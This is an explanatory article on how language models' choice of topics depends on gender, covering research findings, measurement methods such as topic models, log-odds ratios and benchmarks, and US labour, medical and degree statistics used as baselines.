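# Removing gender-associated topic distributions from language model outputs

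## What it means for a model's topics to depend on gender

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, then adjust it to work as an assistant such as ChatGPT. Human writing links gender to subject matter, and the models reproduce some of these links. They tend to write about different subjects depending on whether a prompt indicates a woman or a man, and the gender they give a person tends to vary with the subject. Researchers have measured this dependence in stories, job descriptions and replies to everyday requests, and have tried several ways of removing it.

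In OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT answer the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", taken from a public collection of chats, many times, changing only the user's stored name. The letters "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. For a user named Anthony, 95% of the replies proposed engineering projects. For a user named Ashley, about half were about early childhood education. This gap is unusually wide. OpenAI's public summary of the research, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), describes the examples it includes as not typical.

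The percentages arise because ChatGPT can answer the same request in different ways. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The name changes the probabilities but doesn't determine the reply. If one Anthony and one Ashley each got a single reply, the two replies would have the same subject about half the time. Chance can also produce a pair that looks like a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that gives everyone education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half. Even though the name has no influence, a quarter of random pairs would match a woman with education and a man with engineering, and another quarter would do the reverse. Distinguishing this chatbot from the real one requires a large number of replies for each name.

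### Topics, subtopics and gender cues

A topic is the subject of an output, such as medicine or engineering. A model's topic distribution is the share of its outputs that fall under each topic, over many samples from the same kind of prompt. In the "ece" example, the distribution for Anthony has two entries, roughly 5% and 95%. A subtopic is a narrower subject within a topic, such as paediatrics within medicine.

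A dependence can show up at one level and not at another. Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, asked six models, released between 2022 and 2024, whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places in a city. Across all private spaces, only Microsoft's small Phi-3 gave women a significantly higher probability than men. Within the home, however, the models linked the kitchen, the children's room and the walk-in closet to women, and the garage, the game room and the yard to men. These opposite links largely cancel out in an average over the whole home.

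A gender cue is anything in a prompt that signals gender, such as a name, a pronoun or a word like "daughter". Experiments most often use names, which are imprecise. Andrea, for example, is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English and German (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*).

Writing style can also act as a gender cue, so a prompt without names or pronouns may still contain one. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. Only one style included features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Across four models, requests with these features generally drew plainer replies, and they drew less formal ones for all three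 kinds of document. Adding a man's or a woman's name to the request had no such effect. This result concerns the wording of the replies rather than their topics, so it does not conflict with the "ece" example, where the name alone changed the topic.

### Two directions and three people

The dependence between gender and topic can run in either direction. A prompt may give a gender and leave the topic open, as when someone asks for a story about a woman and the model picks her job. Or it may give the topic and leave the gender open, as when someone asks for a story about a carpenter and the model picks a name and pronoun.

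In a fixed collection of texts these are two views of the same counts, because

P(topic | gender) × P(gender) = P(gender | topic) × P(topic).

Both sides equal the share of texts that combine that gender with that topic. So if every gender has the same topic distribution, every topic has the same mix of genders. A language model need not follow this rule, because the two questions are different prompts, each with its own output probabilities. A developer could even out the answers to one question and leave the answers to the other as lopsided as before.

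*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports results in both directions. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as gender or professional field, and the researchers recorded the other attributes the models filled in. When the prompt made the character female, only 3 of the 23 models clearly over-represented administrative jobs. When it gave the character a job in administrative support, women were over-represented in all ten languages. The first result counts models and the second counts languages, so they do not measure which link is stronger, but they do show why a test in one direction cannot replace a test in the other.

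*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) uses two settings, called "gender-given" and "gender-assumed". The gender-given prompts also stated the person's occupation, so they can show how stories about men and women in the same job differ, but not whether the model would choose different jobs for them.

It also matters whose gender the cue signals. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish the person a text is about, the person it speaks to and the person it speaks as. Ashley is the person spoken to. In a story about somebody's daughter, the daughter is the person spoken about. When a chatbot drafts a user's cover letter, it writes as that user. One request can signal different genders for different people, as when a mother asks for a bedtime story about a boy.

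Dinan and colleagues also tested how far the roles overlap. They trained a program to recognise the gender of the person a text is about, and it was correct about 70% of the time. It was nearly as accurate for the gender of the speaker, at 68%, but its accuracy for the gender of the person addressed was 44%, which is worse than guessing between two options. Signals of gender in one role may therefore be of little use in another, and a result about characters in stories need not hold for the users who request those stories.

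### How the associations enter a model

Most of the associations originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. To do this, the model has to learn which words occur together. Lin and Li (2025) explain in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* that these learned associations include links between occupations and genders, so "engineer" may make "male" more probable.

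In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for such links in the training text itself. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open model OLMo, and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" was the most female at 84.8%. The base version of OLMo, which had only been pretrained, reproduced the imbalance in its own writing and slightly enlarged it. The training text was already more male than the American workforce. Writers do not mention things in proportion to how often they happen, which Stańczak and Augenstein discuss as reporting bias.

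The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on example answers, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then on tasks that reward a correct result. Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, after each of these steps. They asked for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and recorded the gender the model supplied. The odds of a woman rather than a man were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after the first step, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The ranking of occupations changed little, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

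The margins of error for the three steps overlap widely, so the evidence for a rise over the base model is much stronger than the evidence for a steady climb from step to step. The base model also received a differently worded prompt because it cannot follow instructions, and the wording may account for some of the first jump.

The cause of the shift is unclear. In the example answers used for the first step, female words outnumbered male words by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. From these counts, one would not expect the odds to more than double. Preference training can also add associations of its own. Su and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score answers during post-training, and found that both gave higher scores to answers that placed women in kitchens and men in garages. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, report that reinforcement learning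 greatly reduced harmful gender stereotypes in OpenAI's models. Both findings may well be correct, because Eloundou and colleagues counted stereotypes that raters judged harmful, while Gadhia and colleagues counted men and women.

### Association, stereotype and harm

A gender-topic association is a statistical dependence between gender and topic, in a body of text or in a model's outputs. The term implies no criticism. "Bias" is more ambiguous. Dinan and colleagues use it in the purely statistical sense, but note that many others reserve it for objectionable differences.

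*StereoDetect* (2025), a paper on recognising stereotypes in text, defines a stereotype as a universal generalisation about a social group, and Lin and Li stress that such fixed notions are detached from how individuals behave. A model's outputs can associate a topic with a gender without expressing a stereotype. For example, mentioning pregnancy more often in stories about women than in stories about men is not in itself a generalisation about all women.

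Whether it is harmful for a model's topics to depend on gender is a separate question. Stańczak and Augenstein, following the scholar Kate Crawford, distinguish allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harm, in which a system portrays a group badly or too rarely. Representational harm includes both stereotyping and under-representation. A model that rarely wrote about women would under-represent them even if it never stereotyped them. Positive stereotypes can also be harmful. *StereoDetect* cites evidence that people may come to behave as a positive stereotype leads others to expect.

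Le Jeune and colleagues designed their study around this separation. They first identified 1,580 over-represented associations by statistical tests alone, then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each association received about eight ratings on a five-point scale and counted as harmful if the median was at least four. About 15% met that threshold, including the link between women and administrative jobs but not the link between old age and retirement. The 15% is best read as a cautious count, because the researchers deliberately set a high threshold, and a panel in another country might have judged the associations differently.

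In the "ece" example, neither reply is offensive and each is a sensible reading of the request, but many of the people who rated the pair judged it a harmful stereotype to give the education projects to a woman and the engineering projects to a man. An engineering student named Ashley would also have had to ask again about half the time. Other differences are harder to judge. OpenAI found that users with female-sounding names more often received stories with female protagonists, which some of them might welcome.

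### What "removal" would mean

Researchers use "debiasing" for any change to data, training, internal states or outputs that is meant to weaken a gender association. The term doesn't specify what the result should look like. If OpenAI wanted Ashley and Anthony to receive the same mix of replies, it would have a parity target. Suggesting education projects 5% of the time for both names would meet that target, and so would suggesting them 50% of the time for both. If OpenAI wanted the replies to reflect how many women and men work in each field, it would have a real-world target, and the replies for the two names would still differ by design. Nobody can say whether an attempt at removal has worked until someone chooses a target, and that choice depends on the use.

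Whether post-training improved OLMo 3's gender balance depends on the baseline. In most of the 15 occupations, the model's outputs featured women more often than American labour statistics would suggest, and post-training widened that gap. But where women were still in the minority, it also brought the outputs closer to an even split. Gadhia and colleagues explicitly use the statistics as a reference point, not as a target.

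A model can also miss both targets. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4 two tasks about places with a strong gender association, such as sports fields and beauty salons. When GPT-4 recommended facilities for a neighbourhood with mostly male or mostly female residents, the researchers wanted gender to make no difference, but it made a very large one. When GPT-4 described the typical users of each place, they wanted the description to match real patterns of use. It did so only 13.5% of the time, mostly because the descriptions left gender out. The test covered just six places, but it suggests that a model can avoid mentioning gender in descriptions and still give advice that depends on gender.

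A target must also specify which genders it covers. Most studies cover only two, which Stańczak and Augenstein listed among the field's main shortcomings after reviewing 304 papers on gender bias in language technology. Sometimes the reason is practical. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, used two categories because the labour statistics do. But comparing only women with men misses some of the most consistent associations on record. When Le Jeune and colleagues specified a non-binary main character, all 23 models over-represented the arts and creative industries in their stories.

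## How the dependence of topic on gender is measured

Researchers test whether a model's topics depend on gender by collecting many outputs for each gender cue, identifying what the outputs are about, and comparing the results. There is no standard method. Some researchers sort whole stories into topics, some count words, and some examine the model's probabilities or internal representations. Their choices affect how large a difference they find, and sometimes whether they find one.

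### Topic models

Researchers who know in advance which topics interest them can label each output by hand or with a program. Those who don't can use a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how often they appear in the same documents. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, usually called LDA.

In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A genetics topic gives high probabilities to "gene" and "dna". Blei, in *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, explains the method through an imaginary process that could have produced the documents. For each document, the process draws a set of topic proportions, such as 70% family and 30% sport. For each word in the document, it then draws a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic. The joint probability is

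p(β, θ, z, w) = ∏ₖ p(βₖ) × ∏_d [ p(θ_d) × ∏ₙ p(z_dn | θ_d) p(w_dn | β, z_dn) ].

Here βₖ is the word list of topic k, θ_d is the set of topic proportions in document d, w_dn is the nth word of document d, and z_dn is the topic that word came from.

Only the words are visible, so an algorithm must infer the topics and proportions that probably produced them. One common algorithm, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning a random topic to each word, then passes through the words many times. At each word it draws a new topic, favouring topics that are already common in that document and contain that word. The analyst can then average the proportions separately for stories about women and stories about men to get a topic distribution for each gender.

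The analyst must choose the number of topics. Blei used 100 for 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. The algorithm has no information about what counts as a subject, and one of the 20 law topics combined "family", "marriage" and "parents" with "woman", "male" and "gender". If a set of stories produced a topic like this, those about women could score highly on it just for containing the word "woman". Analysts can avoid this by deleting names, pronouns and other gender words before running the algorithm.

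In a semi-supervised topic model, the analyst ties some of the topics to chosen seed words, such as feminine pronouns for one topic and masculine pronouns for another, and the algorithm finds other words that tend to appear with each set. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, used this method on stories by Meta's Llama 2 and the Swedish model GPT-SW3. They fitted the model three times to the English stories whose prompts specified an identity. The feminine topic had words about emotions every time, but the masculine topic was about travel in two runs and about parties or a special feeling in the other. The prompts probably caused this, because they came from 51 templates, each with its own situation, and the topics seemed to follow the templates more than the characters.

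The same method produced no distinct topics for race or religion, perhaps because the seed words were too rare. The stories may still differ by the characters' race. When Devinney and colleagues read a separate set of Swedish stories, they found that the opponent was explicitly Black in 64% of violent stories with a white main character.

### Log-odds ratios

Once every output has a topic, the results fit into a small table. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about women and 1,000 about men, with these invented results:

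| Topic | Stories about women | Stories about men | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 300 | 200 | 0.54 |
| Sport | 100 | 200 | −0.81 |
| Other | 600 | 600 | 0 |

The odds of a topic are the number of stories about it divided by the number of stories about anything else. For family, the odds are 300/700 for women and 200/800 for men. The log-odds ratio is the natural logarithm of one divided by the other:

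log[(300/700) ÷ (200/800)] = log 1.71 ≈ 0.54.

A log-odds ratio of zero means no difference, and a positive value means the topic is more common in stories about women. Family and sport both differ by 100 stories, but sport's log-odds ratio is further from zero because a change from 200 to 100 is proportionally bigger than one from 200 to 300. Ranking topics by log-odds ratio therefore tends to put rare topics near the top.

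The ratio alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Its standard error is the square root of 1/300 + 1/700 + 1/200 + 1/800, or about 0.10, so the ratio for family is about five standard errors from zero. If the model had written only ten stories per gender, with three about family for women and two for men, the ratio would still be 0.54, but its standard error would be 1.05 and chance could easily explain the difference.

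Researchers can apply the same calculation to single words, where rare items cause more trouble. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. Very common words such as "to" and "the" dominated the lists when they subtracted one party's word proportions from the other's, and obscure words dominated when they used odds ratios. For example, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

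Their solution was to add imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in proportion to how common the word is in a larger body of text. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. Applied to gender, let y be the number of times a word occurs in one gender's texts, n the total number of words in those texts, α the imaginary occurrences of that word and α₀ the imaginary occurrences of all words together. Then

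δ = log[(y_F + α) / (n_F + α₀ − y_F − α)] − log[(y_M + α) / (n_M + α₀ − y_M − α)]

z = δ / √[1/(y_F + α) + 1/(y_M + α)].

The first line is the log-odds ratio with the imaginary occurrences included. The second divides it by its approximate standard error.

Suppose a word occurs three times in the women's stories and never in the men's, and both sets have the same length. Without a prior, the log-odds ratio is infinite. With a prior that adds half an occurrence to each side, the log-odds ratio is 1.95 and z is 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A common word that occurs 300 times for women and 200 times for men, with 50 imaginary occurrences added to each side, has a log-odds ratio of 0.34 but a z of 4.1. In the Senate speeches, using a prior of this kind removed "the", "you" and "of" from the 20 most Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

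The formula for these z-scores treats every word as an independent draw, but a story that mentions a dragon once will usually mention it again, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Also, in a large enough collection, even a trivial difference will pass 1.96.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) adapted the method to language models in *Marked Personas*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They compared the descriptions of each group with those of a default group, men for gender and white people for race. A word counted as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, the score had to be above 1.96 in both comparisons. The distinctive words included "petite", "delicate" and "grace" for women, "beard", "muscular" and "sports"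 for men, and "identity", "norms" and "expectations" for non-binary people.

The method needs no prepared word list, so it can pick up associations nobody thought to look for. But it produces a list of words, and someone has to decide which topics they belong to. Most of the words it found for women and men concerned appearance, which is unsurprising when the prompt asks for a self-description.

### Word lists

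If researchers already know which subjects they want to compare, they can draw up a list of words for each subject and count the matches. Since outputs differ in length, they usually report a rate:

rate = 1,000 × matches / total words.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used rates like these to compare bedtime stories for daughters and sons. It took the logarithm of the sons' rate divided by the daughters' rate, G = log(rate_S / rate_D), and converted it to a percentage difference with 100(e^G − 1). For example, rates of 22 for sons and 20 for daughters give a G of 0.095, or 10% more for sons.

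A word list that is too short can miss a difference. The career list in the bedtime-story study had eight words and matched only 320 times in nearly 63,000 stories. A list can also create a difference. If a family list includes "mother" but not "father", stories about women will probably seem more concerned with family even when the plots are the same. Cheng and colleagues found a less obvious case when they tried a published list of stereotypes about Black people. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more words from the list than its descriptions of Black people did, partly because the list included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used for white people. The list had no words for the themes that did set the descriptions of Black people apart, such as resilience.

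Muthukumarana and colleagues checked their word lists against human judgement by having three reviewers read 50 pairs of stories and rate the differences in emphasis within each pair. For warmth and concern for others, the ratings and the word counts had a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability. The reviewers agreed well with one another, so careless rating is unlikely to explain the low correlations. The sample is small, but it gives little support for using a count of family words to measure how much a story is about family.

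### Comparing whole distributions

Log-odds ratios and rates describe one topic or word at a time. To summarise all the topics in one number, researchers can use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV = ½ Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|.

In the invented table, total variation is ½(0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. Giving men the same topic distribution as women would mean changing the topic of 10% of the stories about men. Total variation also limits how well anyone could guess the character's gender from the topic. The best strategy, which is to guess a woman for family, a man for sport and either for the rest, is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

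Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD = ½ Σₜ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σₜ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)].

Cheng and colleagues used it to check their word lists, by finding the words that contributed most to the total. Mutual information measures how much knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the topic:

I(G; T) = Σ P(g, t) log₂[ P(g, t) / (P(g) P(t)) ].

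When both genders have the same number of stories, the two formulas give the same result. For the invented table, this is about 0.02 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally common genders. Mutual information has the advantage of dividing exactly into a part between topics and a part between the subtopics within them, but it also depends on the mix of genders in the sample. It would fall if 90% of the stories were about women, even if the topic distribution for each gender stayed the same.

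None of the three measures shows which gender is associated with which topic. All three would stay the same if the two columns of the table were swapped, so that the model wrote more about sport for women and more about family for men. They also treat all topics as equally different from each other, so a change from nursing to medicine counts as much as a change from nursing to motor racing.

Total variation depends heavily on the number of topics, and splitting a topic can never reduce it. If an analyst merged family and sport into "everyday life", the new topic would have 400 stories for each gender, and total variation would fall from 0.10 to zero. If the analyst instead split "other" and found 400 stories about art and 200 about science for women, with the numbers reversed for men, total variation would rise from 0.10 to 0.30.

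Using more topics also leaves fewer stories in each, so chance differences no longer cancel out. If gender had no influence and 2,000 stories, half for each gender, fell randomly into 100 equally common topics, the total variation would still average about 0.18, more than the real difference in the invented table. With only the table's three topics, chance would produce about 0.02. Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information have the same upward bias. Researchers can correct for it by shuffling the gender labels among the stories many times and recalculating the measure each time. If the dependence is real, the original value should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones.

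### Associations between words

Other measures skip the stories and test the associations behind them. The oldest in wide use is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. WEAT compares two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, with two sets of gender words, such as male words A and female words B. For each target word w it calculates

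s(w) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B,

where cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The effect size is

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

A positive d means that the career words are closer to the male words, and the family words closer to the female words, than the other way round.

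WEAT takes little compute and needs no generated text, but it was made for older systems in which every word had one fixed embedding. In a modern language model, a word's embedding changes with its context. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that measures of a model's internal associations have mostly predicted its behaviour in use poorly.

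WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under pairings that either match a stereotype or go against it. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave a version of the human test to three models from 2025. Each model assigned words to pairings such as "Male + Career" or "Female + Family", and later to the reversed pairings. Cohen and Kincaid first estimated how often each model gave a valid answer, so that refusals would not count as mistakes, and then compared accuracy under the two arrangements. For gender and career, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points more accurate with the stereotyped pairings. The gap was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points for GPT-5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. A near-zero gap shows that a model can follow a sorting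 rule under either arrangement, but the same model might still choose very different subjects for stories about women and men.

### Next-word probabilities

Instead of generating text, researchers can present a topic and read off the model's odds of continuing with a female word rather than a male one. Lum and colleagues used the prompt "{occupation} is" and added up the probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and 11 female ones. They scaled the two sums to add up to 1, giving p_m and p_f for each occupation, and calculated three averages over all O occupations:

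neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a).

In the third formula, p_s is the probability of the gender that holds most jobs in the occupation, and p_a is the probability of the other gender. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to female words for nurses and to male words for mechanics. Its skew is zero because the two differences cancel out. Its neutrality score, which is higher for less neutral models, and its stereotype score are both 0.8.

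These probabilities are exact, so they have no sampling error, but they come from a single position in a sentence and can depend on more than the topic. *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (AIhub, 2024), by Catarina Belém and colleagues, summarises a test of this. They chose sentences whose words had almost no association with either gender in the training data, and checked whether 28 models preferred the male or the female version. Every model showed clear preferences. Most favoured "he" in "We appreciate that he's here" but "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous holidays. A raw pronoun probability for "engineer" may therefore include a preference that has little to do with engineering, so it is safer to compare it with other occupations in the same sentence. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so the method cannot be used on their models.

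### Language models as judges

Word counts miss context, and human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to judge the outputs. The judge receives two outputs that differ in their gender cue, along with written criteria, and rates the difference. To check it, researchers compare its ratings with people's using weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

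With linear weights, two ratings that are two points apart on the scale count as twice the disagreement of two that are one point apart. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Muthukumarana and colleagues had an OpenAI model rate their 50 pairs of bedtime stories on the same criteria and five-point scale as the human reviewers. Agreement was weak on the four criteria with enough data (κ from 0.18 to 0.36). They tested one model on one kind of text, and a different model or clearer criteria might do better. Identifying a story's subject is also easier than rating how much it emphasizes warmth. Still, a model used as a judge may have the same associations that are being studied, and these may affect its ratings if its input shows which child each story was for. It is therefore sensible to hide gender cues where possible and to compare a sample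 of the model's ratings with human ratings.

### Standard benchmarks and long text

Developers often report scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Three of the best known are StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ.

StereoSet gives the model a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it. In one example that Lum and colleagues describe, the sentence compares girls with boys and the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. A separate language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The benchmark combines the two as

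language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50,

so a model cannot do well by choosing at random.

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group, with one more stereotyped than the other. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the words the two sentences share, so that a rare name does not decide the result. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the shared words are more probable in the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50.

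BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, describes a situation and asks a question with three possible answers, one of which means "unknown". In some versions the text gives the answer, and in others it doesn't. The bias score is

2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero is ideal. For questions the text doesn't answer, the benchmark multiplies the score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that always replies "unknown" gets zero.

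These scores are weak evidence about topics in long text, mainly because the benchmark supplies the situation and the options, so the model never chooses a subject. A model could learn to answer "unknown" to every open question in BBQ and still write about family more often for women, because writing a story requires choosing a subject. An overall score also combines many stereotypes, so opposite leanings can cancel out. Different benchmarks can even give conflicting results on whether the same debiased model has improved.

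Lum and colleagues tested whether a short benchmark predicts behaviour in longer writing. Their benchmark was the "{occupation} is" task, adapted from the public test collection BIG-bench. They used 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. They compared the benchmark with three more realistic tasks they designed for the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary user for product research, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and the researchers applied the same three formulas to the resulting shares.

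They ran the realistic tasks on nine models, including GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. They compared the results with the short benchmark for only seven models, because GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the necessary probabilities. Across three tasks and three formulas, the rank correlations between the benchmark and the realistic results averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. In all nine comparisons, the model that scored as least biased overall on the benchmark was not the least biased on the realistic task. Correlations between the realistic tasks were not much higher, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

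With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. But a developer who uses a benchmark to choose between models needs a strong one, and the study found no sign of that. The study did not include StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs or BBQ, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Every task gave the model an occupation and observed the gender, so the results don't show whether a short test can predict the subjects a model chooses for women and men.

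## Records of work, study and published text: how gender is spread across subjects

A gender gap in a model's outputs is easier to interpret when compared with the same gap among real people. Gadhia and colleagues needed labour statistics to report that OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than expected in most occupations. Labour statistics show who does a job, and education records show who studies a subject. The gender balance in published writing also depends on whom writers choose to cover and what they mention.

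### Occupations

The most detailed American figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of sampled households. The latest averages are in a set of tables that opens with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. They cover 2025 except October, when a federal shutdown halted the survey. Women made up 47% of workers.

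The share of women in individual occupations ranges from near zero to near 100%. Women were 1.8% of car mechanics, 3.1% of carpenters and 5.1% of firefighters, but 87.3% of registered nurses and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers. The published estimates are 0.0% for bricklayers and 100.0% for skincare specialists because the sample contained few or no exceptions, but exceptions may still exist.

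The Bureau also groups occupations under broad headings, and the share for a heading can be far from the share for the jobs within it:

| Heading | Women, whole heading | Occupation with a low share | Occupation with a high share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 75.3% | Surgeons, 25.9% | Dental hygienists, 95.0% |
| Education and libraries | 74.4% | University and college teachers, 52.3% | Preschool and kindergarten teachers, 97.1% |
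| Community and social service | 69.0% | Clergy, 23.7% | Healthcare social workers, 81.5% |
| Law | 56.0% | Lawyers, 42.9% | Paralegals and legal assistants, 82.4% |
| Arts, design, sport and media | 50.4% | Broadcast, sound and lighting technicians, 10.5% | Interior designers, 82.8% |
| Computing and mathematics | 27.5% | Computer network architects, 8.0% | Web and digital interface designers, 57.0% |

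The arts category has almost equal numbers of men and women, but it combines occupations that are 90% men with others that are 80% women. A model that gave every character in the arts an even chance of being a woman would match the overall figure but misrepresent both groups of occupations.

Jobs that sound interchangeable can have very different shares of women. Women were 17.7% of barbers and 92.0% of hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists. If a researcher sorted stories about both into one hairdressing topic, the matching real-world share would be about 80%, which describes neither group. Women were 26.4% of chefs and head cooks, 43.7% of other cooks and 62.5% of bakers, so an experiment about people who prepare food could have any of three baselines, depending on which job the prompt names.

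### Medicine

"Medicine" shows how much a single figure can conceal, because official sources describe it at several levels of detail. Women are 75% of healthcare practitioners and technicians, a category that includes 3.5 million registered nurses, but about 41% of physicians and surgeons in the same survey. The second figure leaves out radiologists and emergency physicians, because the Bureau publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers.

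The Association of American Medical Colleges publishes a more detailed count based on professional records. Its *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026) reports that women were 39.2% of the 1,044,078 active physicians in 2025. This is close to the survey figure, although the two organisations collect their data very differently. The share of women varied widely by specialty. Women were 67.2% of paediatricians, 65.1% of obstetricians and gynaecologists, and 7.0% of orthopaedic surgeons.

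If a model made 39% of its fictional doctors women, whatever their specialty, it would match the record for medicine as a whole. But it would be 28 percentage points below the recorded share in paediatrics and 32 points above it in orthopaedic surgery. Using the survey's figure for all surgeons, 25.9%, would not be enough to fix the mismatch in orthopaedics, because it is still more than three times the AAMC's figure for that specialty.

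The share of women in a specialty also depends on career stage. The American Medical Association's *These physician specialties have the biggest gender imbalances* reports that women were 23.7% of orthopaedic surgery trainees in 2024–25. They were 7.0% of active orthopaedic surgeons. Active physicians include people who qualified decades ago, and the AAMC found that almost a quarter of all active physicians were 65 or older. A story about a newly qualified surgeon therefore has a different real-world baseline from a story about a head of department, even in the same specialty.

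The share of doctors who are women also varies by location. Women were 51.3% of active physicians in the District of Columbia and 28.1% in Utah. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, announced in 2025 that women had become a narrow majority of licensed doctors for the first time. They were a clear majority of paediatricians but fewer than one in five surgeons. The overall share is noticeably higher than in the United States, but the contrast between these specialties is similar. A model with users in both countries could not match both overall shares at once.

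### Science and engineering degrees

Like "medicine", the label "STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) covers fields with different gender balances. *STEM Talent*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, an American federal agency, reports that in 2024 men earned more degrees than women in engineering, computer science, mathematics and the physical sciences. Women earned most of the degrees in psychology, biology, agricultural sciences and the social sciences. Both patterns held at every level, from two-year associate's degrees to doctorates.

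The National Girls Collaborative Project's *STEM Statistics*, a secondary summary, puts women's share of degrees in 2023 at 78% in psychology, 72% in biology, 24% in physics and 23% in computer science. Women have earned about half of all science and engineering degrees since the late 1990s, but their share differs by up to 55 percentage points between these fields.

The even overall split between women and men depends partly on how many people study each field. NCSES counted 793,867 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2024. Psychology, biology and the social sciences accounted for 55% of them, and engineering and computer science for 30%. Among master's degrees, the proportions were 32% and 50%. Women's overall share would therefore be lower at master's level even if every field had the same mix of women and men at both levels. That share can also change over time as some fields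 grow faster than others. Master's degrees in computer science more than tripled between 2014 and 2024, which gave a mostly male field more weight in the total.

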